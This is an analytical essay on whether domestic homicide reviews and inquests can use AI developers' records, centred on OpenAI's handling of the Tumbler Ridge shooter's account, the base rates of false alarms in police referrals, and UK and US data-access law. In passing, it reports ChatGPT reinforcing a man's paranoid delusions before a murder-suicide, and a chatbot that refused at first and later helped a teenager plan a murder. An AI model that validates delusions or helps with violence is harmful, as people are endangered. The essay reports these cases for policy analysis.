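The simplest model of chance variation is a Poisson model, in which each death occurs independently and the underlying rate is constant. The variance of a yearly count then equals its average. The standard error of the difference between two years is the square root of the two counts added together:

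√(108 + 86) ≈ 13.9

The fall of 22 is about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Even if the true fall were a fifth, comparing one year before with one year after would have only about a one in three chance of producing a significant result.

More years help because real differences add up faster than chance ones. Over five years on each side, the totals would be 540 and 430. The difference of 110 is about 3.5 times the standard error, which is about 31. The table repeats the calculation for other effects.

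| 108 deaths a year fall to | Gap with one year on each side | Gap with five years on each side | Years needed on each side for a gap of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 4.2 standard errors | 9.5 | Less than one |
| 86 | 1.6 | 3.5 | About 1.5 |
| 97 | 0.8 | 1.7 | About 6.5 |
| 103 | 0.3 | 0.8 | About 32 |
| 107 | 0.07 | 0.15 | More than 800 |

The study lengths in the last column are optimistic, since a study that long would still miss the effect about half the time. Deaths are also less regular than the model assumes, because one perpetrator may kill several people.

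Over a longer comparison, other things that affect the number of deaths also change, which is a worse problem. In ten years a country may create new criminal offences, cut or expand its refuges, go through a pandemic, and get better at saving people with stab wounds. Even a clear fall in deaths could then have several causes. England and Wales also introduced DHRs everywhere at once in 2011, so there were no areas without reviews to use as a comparison.

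Local homicide numbers are too small to show whether reviews prevent deaths. In an area with one domestic homicide a year, detecting a 20% fall would take more than 170 years of data from before reviews began and the same from after.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of no effect

Hulley and Young point out that domestic homicides did not fall after DHRs began, which counts against a very large effect. If reviews had halved deaths, as the headline figure from Milwaukee might lead people to hope, the fall should have been obvious within a year or two, unless something else was pushing deaths up just as fast.

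It is much weaker evidence about a moderate effect. If the count were 108 in both the year before reviews and the year after, the 95% confidence interval for the change would still run from a fall of 23% to a rise of 31%. To show that reviews do nothing useful, a study would need an interval narrow enough to exclude any worthwhile benefit, and nobody has produced one.

Homicide counts are unlikely ever to show whether reviews are worth their cost, because the smallest worthwhile benefit is far too small to detect. Preventing one death a year would pay for 250 reviews at the Commissioner's average cost, and preventing three would pay for them at Lambeth's higher figure. Detecting a fall of three deaths a year would take about 90 years of national figures before the fall and another 90 after it. That difficulty does not count in favour of reviews, and their supporters still have to show some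 other result.

### What could be measured instead

Deaths were too rare in the French trial to show an effect, but the researchers could measure harm that came from poor care. Studies of DHRs could similarly measure whether agencies do the things that panels say might have helped.

Several of the failures in Dawn's case are easy to count. A health board could check how often its GPs ask about abuse when a patient reports depression or heavy drinking. The police could count how often officers complete a risk assessment when the victim refuses to answer, and how often a warning about a violent partner reaches the person it is meant for. Suppose GPs asked in 20% of these appointments before a review and 30% afterwards. In an audit of 300 records from each period, that increase would be nearly three standard errors, so a single area could detect it within a year or so. An AI company with many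 flagged accounts could similarly measure changes in how it handles them, even if deaths are rare.

Serious non-fatal violence is another possible measure, and the Milwaukee commission began reviewing non-fatal shootings for a similar reason. This measure is harder to use for domestic abuse because recorded assaults may rise when services improve and more victims come forward, so researchers would also need to look at hospital injuries or survey victims.

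Opinions are weaker evidence. Nearly all of the 48 people interviewed in Milwaukee thought the commission had improved relationships and information sharing. According to the Scottish evidence briefing, Websdale regards better contact between agencies as a common benefit of reviews. Contact may well improve, but people who have spent many hours on a process have reason to think well of it, and better contact doesn't necessarily protect anyone.

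A fairer test would compare areas. The Ugandan study recommends stepped-wedge trials for hospital death reviews, in which every site eventually adopts the change but in random order, so the later sites serve as a comparison for the earlier ones. The Home Office could do the same with a recommendation that many panels have made, such as a prompt on GPs' computers, and measure how often patients disclose abuse and get help. This would test the recommendation, but it would not show whether a death review was needed to think of it, or how many of the patients who got help would otherwise have died.

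## What an AI developer's records would add to a review

British Columbia's claim that one phone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting depends on what OpenAI knew that the police did not. OpenAI staff had reviewed the perpetrator's account eight months before the attack, and police and health services had also dealt with her. A death review would start by putting these contacts on one timeline.

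### A combined chronology of the Tumbler Ridge case

No public body appears to have published such a timeline yet. The one below uses what OpenAI, the police, the chief coroner, journalists and the parties to court cases have made public. Each entry has one of three labels.

"Admitted" means an organisation has acknowledged a fact about its own conduct. Most of these entries come from O'Leary's letter to Canada's AI minister on OpenAI's behalf. Another comes from the gaming platform Roblox, which told CTV News that it had removed an account the perpetrator had used to build a simulated massacre.

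"Officially found" means that the police or the coroner have stated something as fact. The label also covers what detectives told judges when they applied for search warrants, as CFJC Today reported, and the order for an inquest by Baidwan, the chief coroner. Early official statements can turn out to be wrong. In B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), published the day after the attack, the police commander for the province said that officers believed the suspect had acted alone. The Canadian Press' *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) describes a complaint that the FBI had filed by October against a resident of Washington state, who is awaiting trial as an alleged co-conspirator. A rapid review finished in 15 working days would have missed the complaint.

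"Alleged" covers claims in lawsuits and criminal cases that no court has tested. NPR describes the survivors' claims about what happened inside OpenAI. *A timeline before and after mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (The Canadian Press, 2026) draws on documents from the criminal case. *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) reports on conversations with ChatGPT that became public in December.

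| Date | Event | Who held the fact at the time | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2023 | Perpetrator meets the alleged co-conspirator online | The two of them | Alleged | The Canadian Press |
| Over several years | Police visit her home repeatedly over her mental health and apprehend her for assessment | Police, health services, family | Officially found | CTV News |
| Some years before the attack | Police seize guns from the home, then return them to their lawful owner | Police, the owner | Officially found | CTV News |
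| Date not public | She enters an institution after setting fire to her room | The institution, probably family | Alleged | The Canadian Press |
| 2025 | Last police contact with her | Police | Officially found | CTV News |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's automated system detects her account and staff review it | OpenAI | Admitted | O'Leary |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's investigators recommend telling the police, and others overrule them | OpenAI | Alleged; OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account | NPR |
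| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account and decides against a law enforcement referral | OpenAI | Admitted | O'Leary |
| After the ban | She uses a second ChatGPT account | OpenAI's systems, though staff say they were unaware | Admitted | NPR |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | She and the alleged co-conspirator exchange almost 74,000 texts | The two of them, and any platform that stored the texts | Alleged | The Canadian Press |
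| 10 February 2026 | She consults ChatGPT on the day of the attack | OpenAI's systems | Alleged in court documents | Owen |
| 10 February 2026 | Eight victims die at a home and the secondary school; the perpetrator dies of an apparently self-inflicted injury | Police | Officially found | B.C. RCMP |
| 11 February 2026 | Roblox removes her account | Roblox | Admitted | CTV News |
| By 15 February 2026 | OpenAI finds the second account after her name becomes public; the FBI tells Canadian investigators about both accounts | OpenAI, then the FBI and Canadian police | Admitted, and in police warrant documents | O'Leary; CFJC Today |
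| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI sends its letter to the minister | Public | Admitted | O'Leary |
| 3 March 2026 | Chief coroner orders an inquest into the nine deaths | Public | Officially found | Baidwan |

As far as is publicly known, nobody had seen both OpenAI's records and those of the police and health services before the attack. OpenAI's reviewers had read violent conversations, but nothing suggests that they knew about the police visits or the guns. The police knew about the visits and the guns but not the conversations. The same problem arose in Dawn's case, where the GP surgery and the benefits assessor each had only part of the information.

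The timeline has the least detail about public services. Three days after the shooting, police announced in B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that they were reviewing every earlier contact between the perpetrator and officers or other professionals. They have not published the results. According to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was 'obsessed' with guns*, her phone and social media records and the traces on four guns are blacked out in the released warrant documents.

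### Which questions need several organisations' records

| Question | What OpenAI could supply | What others would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| How serious did the danger look in June 2025? | The flagged conversations, the reviewers' notes and the criteria then in force | Police and hospital records of earlier crises |
| Who decided not to refer her, and why? | The record of the decision and the messages around it | Very little |
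| What would the police have done with a referral? | What the company would have told them | The police file on her, and how officers handled similar reports |
| Could anyone have kept guns from her? | Anything she wrote about getting them | Seizure, licensing and tracing records, and the reasons for returning the seized guns |
| Did the danger grow after the ban? | Conversations on the second account, and why staff did not find it sooner | Her texts, and what her family, doctors and the police saw |

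Only the question about OpenAI's own decision depends almost entirely on OpenAI's records. The plaintiffs allege that the investigators thought the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". According to NPR, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of global affairs took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. Dated notes by the people who reviewed the account could settle much of this, and doctors, police and relatives don't have copies.

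The guns show how one organisation's file can mislead. Police seized firearms from the home about two years before the attack and later returned them, a police commander said in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge school shooting suspect was 'hunting,' RCMP says* (2026). The B.C. RCMP update states that police had never seized the main gun used at the school, or the shotgun they believe the perpetrator used at the home. Returning the other guns may therefore have made no difference to the deaths, even though it looks like an obvious missed signal. *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that in late September the head of the national police was still withholding information about the firearms because the investigation was active.

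The claim about one telephone call depends on the police file as much as on OpenAI's. Officers had apprehended the perpetrator under the Mental Health Act before, and a report of violent conversations might have led them to do so again, or to check the house for guns. But an assessment in June or July, seven months before the killings, might have ended with her going home, as earlier ones evidently had. A panel would need to ask the police what they usually did with such reports in 2025.

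OpenAI has itself argued that much of the evidence lies elsewhere. When it asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the claims, it said that the shooting raised questions about local police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that many witnesses and records were in British Columbia. OpenAI had a tactical reason to argue this, but the point is correct. The province complained that OpenAI had refused to give it the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The inquest could bring the two sets of records together, since its scope includes mental health care, access to guns, and how online platforms and AI companies share information with the police (CFJC Today, 2026, *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*). However, the chief coroner said he could not compel OpenAI to take part.

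### What OpenAI's letter commits it to

O'Leary committed OpenAI to providing direct contacts for Canadian police and regularly checking its automated filters. The company would also work with the Canadian government and outside experts on its criteria for referrals, including how open it should be about its reports to the police. It would direct users in distress to local help, such as a helpline, and get better at finding banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous.

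Most of the commitments in OpenAI's letter would be easy to check with the company's records. OpenAI could publish how many users it refers to police in each country, how long a referral takes to reach the right force, and how many banned users it finds on new accounts. The letter contains no targets or dates for this work and doesn't name anyone outside the company to confirm that it is done. A domestic homicide review's action plan would normally include an owner and a date for each action.

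The letter's best-known statement is that OpenAI would now report the old account to the police. According to O'Leary, staff looked for "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025 and decided that the conversations fell short of it, but the revised criteria are looser. OpenAI told the provincial government the same thing, according to CP24 (2026), and Premier David Eby called it "cold comfort" for the families. Eby wants a national minimum standard for reporting because he thinks AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own.

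The admission leaves open whether anyone rechecked the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rule, and O'Leary mentions no such check. O'Leary dates OpenAI's work with experts on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, so at least some of it probably came before the shooting. If the new rule was in force by the autumn of 2025, a check might have produced a referral while the perpetrator was still alive and using her second account. If the rule took effect only in January, there was hardly time. A panel would want the date of the change and the number of old cases that staff reopened.

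The statement is also hard to test. The people who made it already knew how the case had ended, which introduces hindsight bias. They also did not disclose how many other accounts they would refer to the police under the same criteria. That number matters because a rule that flags a hundred other accounts is very different from one that flags a hundred thousand.

### What conversations added in other deaths

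Victims' conversations can be as useful as perpetrators'. Aurora Tila was 13 when her former boyfriend murdered her in the Italian city of Piacenza. Judges treated her questions to ChatGPT as evidence that he had been stalking her, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in Aurora Tila Stalking and Murder Case*. According to the headlines, she asked what a toxic relationship is and whether she should leave. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, keeps a public monitor of harm involving AI, and much of its text is machine-written. One of its notes on this case attributes the questions to the killer, not Tila, so a review panel should read the judgment itself.

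Aurora wrote those questions during the relationship, before anyone knew how it would end. Dawn's panel had to reconstruct how she saw her relationship largely from what relatives recalled after her death. A victim who never called the police or told her doctor anything may still have described her situation to a chatbot, and that may sometimes be the only account in her own words.

A panel would still have to compare the conversations in such a record with other evidence, as it does with a GP's notes. Someone may ask a question for a friend, or out of curiosity after watching a film. In a controlling relationship, the abuser may read the victim's phone, which affects what she dares to type, and may write some of the messages himself.

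Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, took his own life in May 2025. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a detective told the inquest about Luca's conversation with ChatGPT some hours before he died. The conversation showed that he was struggling, which his parents had not known, but it came very late. The inquest also heard that a "bully or be bullied" culture at his former school had been "formative" in his difficulties, which probably began long before that night. The coroner expressed concern about AI but felt unable to act because its scope was growing so much.

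The police evidence at that inquest covered what Luca and the chatbot wrote to each other. Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether its filters detected the conversation and, if they did, what happened next. When the police already have someone's phone, these records may be the most useful thing a developer can add.

In Prestatyn, north Wales, Tristan Roberts murdered his mother, Angela Shellis, after using a chatbot to plan the killing. According to the OECD's *Teenager Uses AI Chatbot to Plan and Execute Mother's Murder in Wales*, the chatbot refused at first but later gave him advice, and he received a life sentence. Of the deaths discussed here, this one fits the British system best, because a son killed his mother, which should meet the test for a domestic homicide review. In Wales, that now means a Single Unified Safeguarding Review. It is unclear whether the regional board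 has commissioned one, or whether its terms of reference would cover the chatbot. If they do not, a panel could examine all of Roberts's contact with schools, doctors and the police without examining the conversations in which he planned the murder.

### What chat logs can and cannot establish about cause

A complete log contains what the user typed, what the chatbot replied, and when. A review panel can use it to establish whether the user or the chatbot raised an idea first, whether the chatbot discouraged violence, ignored it or went along with it, and whether the user came back to the subject. If a user later did exactly what a reply had described, the log is good evidence that the reply helped with the act. With the company's internal records, the panel can also establish when staff learned of the danger.

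However, to show that the chatbot caused the death, someone would have to know what the person would have done without it, and no log contains that information. The two killings below show why this is hard to determine.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Press reports collected in OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* describe long conversations in which ChatGPT supported his delusion that his mother and others were plotting against him, but also suggested that he seek professional help. His logs could show that the replies reinforced the delusion, and perhaps that his beliefs became more extreme after particular exchanges. But delusions can also grow worse without a chatbot, and a reader who knows about the murder could easily quote only the harmful replies and leave out the sensible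 ones in the same transcript.

Samuel Whittemore killed his wife, Margaux, in Maine in February 2025. Forensic psychologists testified that he had bipolar disorder with psychotic features and had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1491* (2026). A court found him not criminally responsible. The reports do not establish that the chatbot told him to be violent. Heavy use may have made his illness worse, or the illness may have caused the heavy use, since mania can keep people awake and talking for most of the night. In the second case, a friend or doctor who knew about the heavy use might have recognised it as a symptom. A panel could learn from that without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing.

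Another difficulty is that a chatbot is seldom the only influence on a person. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the perpetrator and the alleged co-conspirator exchanged about 380 texts a day for more than six months, if the figure in the court documents is right. A panel that read only the ChatGPT logs would probably overstate the chatbot's influence, which it would miss if it read only the texts. It would need to compare the two by date before judging what either contributed.

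The logs will still matter a great deal in court. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge who ordered their release called ChatGPT's replies a central issue and noted that the user had told it she was a minor struggling with her mental health. For a review, it is more useful that she disclosed both things in writing, because a panel could ask whether the company's systems treated users who made such disclosures differently, and whether they should.

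### Why most reports to the police would be false alarms

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that a company's filters flag 100,000 users in a year, and that ten of them will later attack someone. (These figures are invented.) Staff apply a test that picks out eight of the ten attackers. It also wrongly picks out 1% of the other 99,990 users, or about 1,000 people.

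8 ÷ (8 + 1,000) ≈ 0.8%

The company would report 1,008 people to the police. About one in 126 of them would be a future attacker, and two other future attackers would not be reported.

A report with a 0.8% chance of being right still has some value, because in this example a reported user is about 80 times as likely to attack someone as the average flagged user. Whether the report does more good than harm depends on the response. Looking up a name on a police computer does little harm, whereas sending armed officers to 1,000 homes would frighten many people who had done nothing wrong and could get someone killed.

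Pooling records helps here. Suppose the police check all 1,008 names and find earlier calls about violence, weapons or a mental health crisis for six of the eight attackers and for 5% of the others. That leaves 56 people, of whom six will attack someone, or about one in nine. Neither the company nor the police could have produced such a short list alone. But the second check misses two more attackers, and the 50 innocent people still on the list are those with a police record or a history of illness. Hulley and Young have a similar worry about agencies selecting cases by prior contact.

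The company also has to do the first screening of messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Rushed reviewers will probably miss more attackers and report more innocent people.

A company faces this trade-off however strict its rule is. The table below applies three rules to the same invented users.

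| Rule | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Others reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 7 | 50 | 5.7% |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Loose | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the strict rule to the middle one adds 190 false reports for each additional attacker reported, and moving from the middle rule to the loose one adds 4,500. Many people would accept 190 false reports for a chance to prevent a school shooting but not 4,500, especially since the police will not stop every attacker they hear about.

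### Why deaths alone cannot set the threshold

Now suppose the company reviews only the ten attacks. It would learn that the strict rule caught three attackers, the middle rule caught eight, and the loose rule caught all ten. The fourth column of the table would be blank, because the sample includes nobody who was wrongly reported. On that evidence, the loose rule would look best, and a rule that reported every user would look just as good.

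The same thing happens with individual warning signs. A panel might find that eight of the ten attackers had written about violence without naming a target, and recommend that staff refer everyone who does so. That would be a good rule if 100 other flagged users had written such things, but it would swamp the police if 20,000 had. The panel couldn't tell from the ten files which was the case.

Reviews of deaths are also one-sided. They include cases in which the company did not alert the police and someone died, but they leave out people who stopped confiding in anyone after a police visit and attacks that the police prevented. Each new death therefore becomes a reason to loosen the criteria for police referrals, and the reviews never provide a reason to tighten them. OpenAI's revised criteria may well be an improvement, but Tumbler Ridge alone cannot show whether they are, because it is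 a single case in which a referral would have been right.

To set a threshold, the company also has to study flagged users who did not attack anyone. It could draw 1,000 such accounts at random from the same period, mix in the accounts of known attackers, and give them all to reviewers who do not know which are which. The reviewers would apply the old criteria and then the new ones. If ten of the 1,000 comparison accounts met the new criteria, the best estimate of the false alarm rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Among 100,000 flagged users, that would mean roughly 500 to 1,800 false reports. This estimate would be precise enough to distinguish the middle rule in the table from the loose one.

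OpenAI could test O'Leary's statement by having reviewers who do not know the outcome apply the revised criteria to a set of accounts that includes the Tumbler Ridge one. If they chose that account and few others for referral, the criteria would deserve a good deal of confidence. The statement would mean much less than it appears to if they passed over the account or chose it along with hundreds of others.

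Comparison cases would not remove all the uncertainty. With only ten known attackers, a rule that catches eight could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The company can narrow that range only by studying more attacks, ideally together with other developers. It also needs to know what became of the people it did not report. An AI company seldom finds out whether a banned user later hurt someone, unless the case reaches the news. The police could tell it that, as well as what officers found when they followed up a referral. Without this information, a company can count how many people a rule would report, but it cannot work out how many attacks the reports prevent.

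Reading the comparison accounts also intrudes on the privacy of people who, as far as anyone knows, have harmed nobody. Staff will already have read parts of some of these accounts when the filters flagged them. Reading them again with names removed is a smaller intrusion than a mistaken police visit, and a badly set threshold would lead to such visits for many more people.

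## Whether developers can be made to share records, and at what legal risk

No law obliges an AI developer to take part in a domestic homicide review (DHR). AI developers are not among the bodies that the Home Secretary can direct to do so under section 9 of the Domestic Violence, Crime and Victims Act 2004. A panel can still ask a company in San Francisco for records, written answers or a meeting, but it cannot use section 9 to compel a response. The chair can report a refusal, which some companies would rather avoid.

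### What other reviews can demand

On paper, offensive weapons homicide reviews have more power than DHRs to obtain a developer's records. The bodies running them can require information from any person likely to hold it, which can include a company, and can ask a court to enforce the request. Safeguarding reviews in England have similar powers. But under the *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022*, there is no duty to hold a weapons review if the death may qualify for a DHR. If a man fatally stabs his wife, the review therefore probably cannot demand records from a private company, as it could if he had killed a stranger.

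Even the stronger power may achieve little against a company whose staff and data are in California, because an English injunction is hard to enforce there. Scotland's 2025 Act gives public agencies the duty to take part, and a Scottish panel would have the same difficulty with a foreign company.

California's law on county domestic violence death review teams allows people and agencies to share confidential information with a team but does not require them to.

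### The Leo Barber inquest

A coroner has more power than a review panel, but an inquest in south London showed that this power may achieve little against an American company. Leo Barber took his own life in November 2023, aged 16. His mental health had worsened severely that summer and autumn, and he was living at home under the care of crisis services. In August he had used his Gmail address to join an online forum where people discussed suicide. In *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025), a prevention of future deaths report addressed to Google, the coroner found that the forum had probably reinforced Leo's decision and so contributed to his death.

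Leo's posts showed that he had read other material on the forum, but there was no evidence of what it was. Section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, demand information from online services to help a coroner investigate a child's death. Gritt served a notice asking Ofcom to use this power to obtain evidence of Leo's online activity from Google. Google provided nothing under the procedure.

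The police could examine Leo's activity only because his parents had what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Without these, Gritt wrote, the investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete" on a matter of grave concern.

Google (2025) replied on 3 December, the day before the deadline. It said that Google LLC, an American company, controls British users' data, and that the US Stored Communications Act forbids Google LLC to hand over stored content except in limited circumstances. Google thought none of these applied. It said it was discussing the problem with Ofcom and the government, but it did not promise to act differently next time.

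Google also wrote that it had told Ofcom it could not comply with any formal notice, "if one had been issued". This suggests that Ofcom asked, was told no, and never served a formal notice. If so, nobody tested the power in section 101. Gritt took no position on which country's law should prevail, and an English court might have rejected Google's argument. Google could then have had to choose between disobeying a British regulator and breaking American law.

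### What US law forbids and permits

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing their content. The exceptions include a warrant from a US court and consent from the sender or recipient. The Act has no exception for civil lawsuits, foreign inquests or death reviews.

In 2012, a federal judge in California refused to make Facebook produce records from the account of Sahar Daftary, who had died in a fall from a Manchester apartment block in 2008. Her British family wanted the records because they might show her state of mind. The judge refused to compel Facebook, but he added that it was free to decide that the family could consent on her behalf, and to hand the records over voluntarily.

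In 2017, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the administrators of a dead man's estate could consent to the release of his Yahoo emails. Such consent permits a company to disclose emails but does not oblige it to. In most US states, an executor can obtain the content of a user's messages if the user had agreed to this or a court orders it. Google lets users choose who receives parts of their data after they die, and gives relatives a template for the US court order they would otherwise need.

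Relying on consent from an estate is particularly dangerous in cases of domestic abuse. If a woman takes her own life, the person entitled to administer her estate may be the husband whose behaviour the panel is examining. He could refuse consent, or obtain her conversations with the AI system and read what she wrote about him.

Police have a better way to get records than review panels do. Google's letter refers them to a legal assistance treaty and to a newer agreement between Britain and the United States, which lets British authorities seek data directly from American companies. The newer agreement covers serious crime, so detectives investigating a murder may already have the suspect's chats by the time a domestic homicide review begins, and the panel could learn about them from the police. This route isn't available after an apparent suicide in which police suspect no crime.

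The ban on disclosure applies to the content of messages. The same Act allows a company to give a foreign authority other account records, such as login dates. A company's own notes on why it banned a user and whether to tell the police should also mostly fall outside the ban, except where they quote the user, because they are not messages stored for a customer. The main reason to withhold these notes is the fear of being sued.

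It is also unclear how well the 1986 Act fits chatbots. An email company stores messages between other people, whereas an AI developer runs the system the user is talking to. A lawyer could argue that the developer is the recipient of the user's messages and can therefore consent to their disclosure. A developer that wanted to help might test this argument by sharing records, but others could cite the uncertainty as a reason to refuse.

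| Route to a developer's records | Who can use it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Request from a DHR panel | The chair | The company can refuse |
| Demand in a weapons or safeguarding review | The bodies running the review | Hard to enforce abroad |
| Section 101 of the Online Safety Act | Ofcom, to help a coroner | Children's deaths and regulated services only; conflict with US law over content |
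| UK–US agreement on electronic data | Police and other authorities investigating crime | Serious crime only |
| Consent on behalf of a dead user | Executor or administrator | The company may insist on a US court order |
| Disclosure in a US lawsuit | The parties | Someone has to sue, and the records may stay sealed |

### Keeping the data until someone can ask for it

These arguments take time, and some platforms automatically delete the data of users who stop logging in (Ofcom, 2025), so Parliament has concentrated on preserving data. Since 30 September 2025, Ofcom has had a duty to order regulated services to keep a dead child's data once a coroner gives it certain information (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2025). An earlier version of the measure applied only if the coroner suspected suicide, but the government dropped that condition (5Rights Foundation, *5rights welcomes data bill changes on access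 to data for child inquests*).

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further and will require coroners to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17. Ofcom will then order services to preserve the data, so preservation will not depend on a coroner thinking to ask for it. Exceptions cover deaths that the coroner has no duty to investigate and those in which the data is irrelevant. As of July 2026, the government had not brought the main duty into force.

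In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who has campaigned for these powers, objected to the second exception. She accepted that the rule should not cover a child who dies in a road accident or of an illness in hospital, but thought the government's wording "too broad". The Act kept an exception in almost the same words, so a coroner has to judge within days whether a child's online life is relevant. That may be hard to know before anyone has looked at it. Luca Cella Walker's parents, for example, had not known he was struggling.

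Under the new rule, companies will have to keep the data for six months, down from one year now, unless the coroner asks for longer. Leo's inquest finished almost 22 months after he died, so a coroner who forgot to extend the order could lose the evidence.

These orders would not have solved Gritt's problem, because they preserve data without disclosing it. The Home Office's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), defends them partly on that ground. Google could have kept everything in Leo's account and still refused to let the coroner see it. The orders also cover only children, while nearly all DHRs concern adults. After an adult's death, a panel can ask a developer not to delete anything, but the developer can refuse.

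### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Some chatbots fall outside these rules altogether. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out three conditions that together put a chatbot outside the Online Safety Act:

- users can interact only with the chatbot, and not with one another;
- it does not search several websites or databases when it answers;
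- it does not generate pornographic content.

ChatGPT can search the web, so it probably counts as a regulated search service. If so, section 101 could have applied to Luca's conversations with it, because he was 16. A companion chatbot that answers only from its own model would be outside the Act, even if a child had confided in it regularly. Coverage depends on how the product works, which has little to do with whether it holds evidence about a death.

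This has already limited Ofcom. It opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) from DCMS, the government department responsible for digital policy. On 8 December 2026, DCMS opened a consultation on bringing more chatbots under the Act. It closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027.

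But the change may not help coroners. The government's new power concerns illegal content and the use of AI to commit certain offences. Regulations could require a company to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide without giving Ofcom a way to obtain a dead child's conversations. Ofcom's access will depend on whether ministers extend section 101 along with the safety duties.

A High Court ruling has strengthened Ofcom's general powers to demand data from services that the Act covers. Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok challenged its demands for data on harmful content, complaints and moderation since January 2024, and lost. According to *Tech giants face tougher Ofcom demands after High Court ruling* (Koopman, 2026), the judges held that Ofcom could gather such data without first naming an investigation. A company that calls a demand excessive must also show how much extra work it involves.

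The ruling did not concern coroners or the private messages of people who have died, so it does not resolve Google's objection. But Ofcom could use the same powers to ask a regulated chatbot company how many accounts its staff flag for violence and what they do next. The answers would be useful to a review panel and would not include anyone's messages.

### What companies have given without a court order

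Meta and Pinterest sent senior staff to London in September 2022 to give evidence at the inquest into the death of Molly Russell. Molly was 14 when she died in November 2017, after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide online. Pinterest's witness admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it, and apologised. Meta's witness defended much of what Molly had seen on Instagram. The coroner concluded that such material had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way.

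Meta cooperated slowly and incompletely, according to *Extending the Duty of Candour to tech companies* (2025), a letter to a justice minister from Molly's family's charity, the Molly Rose Foundation, and dozens of other campaigners, bereaved parents and academics. They write that Meta supplied some evidence the night before a hearing, and that the family had to ask for a postponement because Meta had not followed the coroner's directions. Meta took until the month before the final hearing to disclose more than 1,000 posts that Molly had engaged with. After persistent questioning, the coroner established that Meta could have provided the full data but was unwilling to. Meta also refused to release research that its own witness relied on.

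This account comes from one side, but its signatories include people who went through the process and one former Meta manager. The evidence still allowed the coroner to reach a finding about social media that would have been difficult to reach without it. Gritt reached a similar finding about Leo's forum, but needed Leo's parents' passwords to do so.

Much of the Instagram evidence consisted of posts that other people had published, whereas Leo's Google account would have held private material. That may partly explain why Google disclosed less. Chatbot conversations are also private, so a developer that wanted to refuse would probably follow Google's example.

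The Russell inquest changed the law more than it changed the companies. The coroner sent a prevention of future deaths report to several platforms and the government. Molly Rose Foundation's *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report* calls the platforms' replies "underwhelming and unsurprising". But The Justice Gap's *Tech companies to allow access to data for child death inquests* describes how the case strengthened a campaign by bereaved families, and how Kidron secured what became section 101.

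Another inquest should show whether the newer powers work. In July 2026, the High Court ordered a fresh inquest into the death of Jools Sweeney, a boy whose first inquest lasted 23 minutes and heard no live witnesses. *High Court quashes Jools Sweeney inquest, orders fresh hearing* (Carter, 2026) reports that his mother, Ellen Roome, will seek his social media data through the coroner, and that TikTok did not oppose the new inquest. The first inquest was in 2022, so some of the data may no longer exist.

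British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, is also relying on cooperation, since he cannot compel OpenAI to take part in the Tumbler Ridge inquest. In March, before the first wave of lawsuits in California, he told reporters that most businesses cooperate because it is in their interest, CFJC Today reports. The inquest will examine the deaths in public before a jury of five to seven people, according to BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner’s statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Anything an OpenAI witness told that jury would therefore also reach the lawyers suing the company.

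The campaigners who wrote to the justice minister asked for a duty of candour on technology companies, to match the one that a bill then before Parliament would place on public officials. Companies would have to give a coroner relevant information without waiting to be asked. However, the proposal covers only companies regulated under the Online Safety Act, so it would miss the same standalone chatbots as section 101. Google's argument would also apply, because a British duty to volunteer messages conflicts with the American ban as much as a British order does.

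### Candour and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

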